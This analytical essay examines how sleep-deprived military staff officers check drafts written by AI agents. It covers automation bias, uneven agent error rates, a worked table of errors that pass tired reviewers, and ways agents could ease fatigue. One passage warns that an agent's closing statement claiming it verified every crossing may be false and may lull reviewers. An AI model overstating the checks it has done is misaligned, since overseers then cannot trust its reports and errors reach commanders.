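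Agents also increase the share of staff work that consists of checking. Michael gives the example of a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and that a language model can help to draft in five. If a careful review takes another ten hours in either case, checking rises from about 5% of the total work to 67%. The staff would then spend most of its time looking for mistakes in text it did not write, which is the kind of long, dull work that suffers most from sleep loss.

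The officer may also lose control of the pace, because an option that arrives within seconds can create pressure to answer just as quickly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI shortens the time they have to intervene. A commander can restore some of that time by setting a deadline that suits the officer reviewing the option.

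A tired captain's draft often shows signs of struggle, such as an unfinished sentence or a unit named twice, and a reader who sees one slip may look harder for others. An AI agent's draft is likely to read as fluently where it names the wrong bridge as it does everywhere else. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators too deferential.

Readers cannot count on recognizing machine writing by its style, let alone spotting its errors that way. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news articles and could not reliably distinguish those written by any of the six language models tested from those written by people. The study used news articles, not military estimates, and an officer usually knows where a draft came from. But knowing that an agent wrote a 400-sentence draft doesn't help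 an officer find the eight sentences that are false.

The loss of the drafter's knowledge may matter more. An officer who builds a fuel estimate by hand has to look up each battalion's figure and trace the route, and is likely to remember some of it at 0400. An officer who only reads the finished estimate can still compare a total with its source, but is less likely to notice that the route uses the wrong bridge. Canter warns that too much automation of analysis leads to a staff that can't explain how it reached a conclusion except by copying the model's text.

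The problem could grow if agents take over the running estimate, which is where *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) says the military should start. Each officer would then know less of what the estimate contains, even though it might be more complete.

People may also hesitate to abandon a plan that a machine proposed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 war game at the U.S. Army War College in which one team asked a language model for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one player still deferred to the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of this.

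The paper describes its evidence as anecdotal, and the model was GPT-4o, which is long out of date. Nothing suggests that the players were short of sleep. Still, the failure that matters here was the player's, and a newer model would not necessarily prevent it. Someone who has seen an agent get everything right for a week may defer to it more.

### Where current agents go wrong

Error rates from older models are a poor guide to how often a night shift will encounter errors in late 2026. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark tests recall, whereas an agent drafting a fuel estimate can read the battalions' reports.

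More recent results suggest that errors have become rarer on many tasks but are hard to predict. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reviews published task results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed both attempts at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

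Nichols picked these two tasks for their contrast, and neither is staff work. But if agents err in the same uneven way when they draft estimates, an officer can't judge what needs checking by how difficult it is. When a human drafts the estimate, it makes sense to concentrate on the hard parts, such as the timing of four columns over one road, and skim the easy ones. An agent might get the timing right but name the wrong bridge, and a tired officer who skims the easy lines to save effort would miss the error.

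An agent's good record on one task is also weak evidence that it will do another well. An agent that has added up fuel requirements correctly for a month may get the total wrong when a battalion reports in gallons instead of litres.

An easy precaution is to give the agent the same job twice and compare the results. Where the two drafts disagree, at least one is wrong, and the officer knows where to look. The comparison won't reveal an error that appears in both drafts, which can happen if both used the same outdated report. A second agent running on the same underlying model may also miss the same errors as the first. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the wider danger "algorithmic monoculture", meaning that common AI systems reduce the variety of thinking a force needs to recognise surprise or deception.

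The agent's account of its own work needs checking too. A statement at the end of an estimate that the agent has verified every river crossing is particularly dangerous, because a tired reader may treat it as permission to stop checking. Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, told Defense One that the danger was a confident agent running without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A logbook would let the officer see whether the agent had opened the map.

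An agent that can use a calculator should rarely make an arithmetic error like the wrong total of 96,000 litres. If so, more of the errors left for the officer to catch will come from missing reports, outdated sources and claims that don't fit the ground. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have published a count of the errors in agents' staff estimates. If it is right, tired officers would be left checking plausibility, which the evidence gives least reason to trust them to do, rather than checking numbers, which they can still do slowly and well.

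### Four hundred claims in one shift

A calculation can show how a reviewer's tiredness affects the number of errors that reach the commander. All its figures are assumed. During one shift, agents deliver estimates containing 400 checkable claims, of which 2%, or eight, are wrong. A rested officer has time to check all 400 and catches 80% of the errors.

A tired officer who works carefully still catches 80% of the errors in the claims they check, but checks fewer claims. At the Walter Reed estimate of a quarter less throughput per day without sleep, the officer would check 300 of the 400 claims after one night and 200 after two. Errors are spread evenly across the claims, and those the officer doesn't reach go forward unchecked. In the last row of the table, a deadline forces the officer to judge all 400, and the catch rate falls to 50%.

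| Reviewer | Claims checked | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 400 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% throughput | 300 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 50% throughput | 200 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Rushed through all 400 | 400 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

These figures are averages over many shifts. After one night without sleep, an officer lets through twice as many errors as when rested, and after two nights, three times as many. The officer is no less careful, and most of the additional errors are in claims nobody read.

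Rushing lets fewer errors pass than careful work at half speed (4 instead of 4.8), but more than careful work at three-quarters speed. In general, rushing is better only if the officer catches a larger share of all the errors that way. Here that means catching more than 40% to do better than careful work at half speed, or more than 60% to do better than careful work at three-quarters speed.

The table leaves out an advantage of careful work. An officer who rushes sends the commander 400 claims that all look approved, while one who stops after 200 can mark the other 200 as unread. Four of the 4.8 errors are then in the marked half.

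The order in which an officer reads the claims also matters. If half of the errors are in the 100 claims about things that changed overnight, an officer working at half speed who reads those first, and then 100 of the others, lets about 3.7 errors pass, which is fewer than if the officer rushed.

The 80% catch rate may be far too high. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* covers what appears to be the same research as the puzzle experiment with feedback and bonuses, and gives an overall rate of 19.7% for overruling faulty AI reasoning. At that rate, a rested officer who read all 400 claims would miss 6.4 of the eight errors, more than in any row of the table, and tiredness would be the smaller problem. Trained officers checking claims against source documents should do better than people solving puzzles with an assistant, but nobody knows by how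 much.

Better agents may not solve the problem if a headquarters responds by asking them for more work. Suppose the share of wrong claims falls to 1% but the number of claims doubles to 800. There are still eight errors, but a rested officer can now read only half of the claims, so 4.8 errors get through instead of 1.6. To bring that number back to 1.6, the agents' error rate would have to fall to about one claim in 300.

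### How agents could relieve fatigue

Agents may also reduce the tiredness that makes checking unreliable. If they save a staff several hours of drafting a day, officers could sleep for some of those hours. The agents might also produce better drafts than people who have been awake all night.

The evidence for the time saved is mostly testimony from officials who favour the technology. Besides Michael's example of 200 hours cut to five, another Pentagon official, Jacob Glassman, has described a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress, which the team itself considered its best in five years. Glassman did not identify the report. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, retells the story but adds that nobody has established whether the work is good.

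Richards and Arrington describe a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base that gives firmer numbers on the quality of plans. An AI system and human planners both drew up courses of action, and judges assessed whether each plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

| | Time taken | Plans rated viable |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Under 1 minute | 97% |
| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% |

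If planners manage only 48% in a trial, exhausted planners might do worse. But Richards and Arrington add that the vendor had cleaned up the data before the software saw it, and that the trial lasted only two weeks. A headquarters at night gets late or contradictory reports, which somebody has to sort out before the software can use them. One operator called the AI's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

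A tired reviewer would miss fewer errors if AI agents drafted even modestly more accurately than exhausted officers. Suppose the officers got 5% of the 400 claims wrong and the agents got 2% wrong. A reviewer at 75% throughput would miss eight of the officers' errors but 3.2 of the agents'. If the agents also saved enough time for the reviewer to sleep and return to full speed, the reviewer would miss only 1.6. Both steps are plausible, but the second depends on whether people use the saved time to sleep.

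Staff officers may not use the time that AI agents save them to sleep. On the 1978 exercise in Germany, senior officers stayed awake even when they had little to do. Commanders may also ask for more products, or the armed forces may cut posts. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends smaller staffs with AI because large ones are too slow and too easy to attack. Richards and Arrington also favour smaller staffs, but they warn that removing too many people makes a headquarters less able to absorb shocks. Their concern applies to sleep as well. If a desk goes from two officers to one because an agent does the drafting, nobody is left to check the agent's work while that officer sleeps.

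Agents have a clearer advantage in work that tired people neglect. An agent does not tire, so at 0400 it could still read all two hundred routine messages and flag the one-line fuel correction. It could also keep the map and running estimates current when nobody is waiting for them. Two of the artillery teams largely failed to do this with their weather corrections. Richards and Arrington say AI can reconcile competing inputs and revise an analysis continuously as conditions change. They give no figures on how often AI misses a message, so a headquarters would have to measure that itself.

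Software is also well suited to checking numbers, because it can compare a figure with its source as accurately on the fifth night as on the first. Suppose 240 of the 400 claims are figures with a source on file, and software catches 95% of the errors among them. The officer can then read the remaining 160 claims, even at half speed. If the officer still catches 80% of the errors in those, about 0.9 errors pass in total, fewer than a rested officer lets through alone. If the officer catches only half, because these are the harder checks, the total is about 1.8. Both totals are well below the 4.8 errors that pass when the tired officer works without the software. The improvement comes from giving the officer less to check, and it would disappear if the headquarters filled the time with other work.

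Agents might help with plausibility checks too. Canter suggests using an AI tool as a devil's advocate to criticise a plan. The tool's list of questions, such as "Does this route cross the right river?", could include some that a tired officer, like Horne's sleepless students, fails to ask. With the question already written down, the officer would only have to look at the map.

However, such a list can have the same gaps as the plan. Wilcox and Metcalf describe another exercise from July 2025, in which student strategists proposed a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. None of them considered Taiwan, and the language model's output didn't include it either. Today's models might well include it. But a tired officer with a long list of sensible questions may be less likely to ask whether one is missing.

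Most of the evidence on both sides therefore comes from rested people or from claims about efficiency. Tests in which sleep-deprived officers check a language model's estimates are hard to find, although armed forces may have run some without publishing them. The closest experiments used other kinds of machine, such as the Berlin simulator, where students checked more carefully at night but could see any reading they needed with one click.

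An agent could give a staff officer something similar by putting the original message beside each figure and a map extract beside each crossing. Canter also proposes specialists who check AI output for errors that make no sense in context. A brigade that can spare one for the night shift would have a second reader who had not spent the evening working on the plan.
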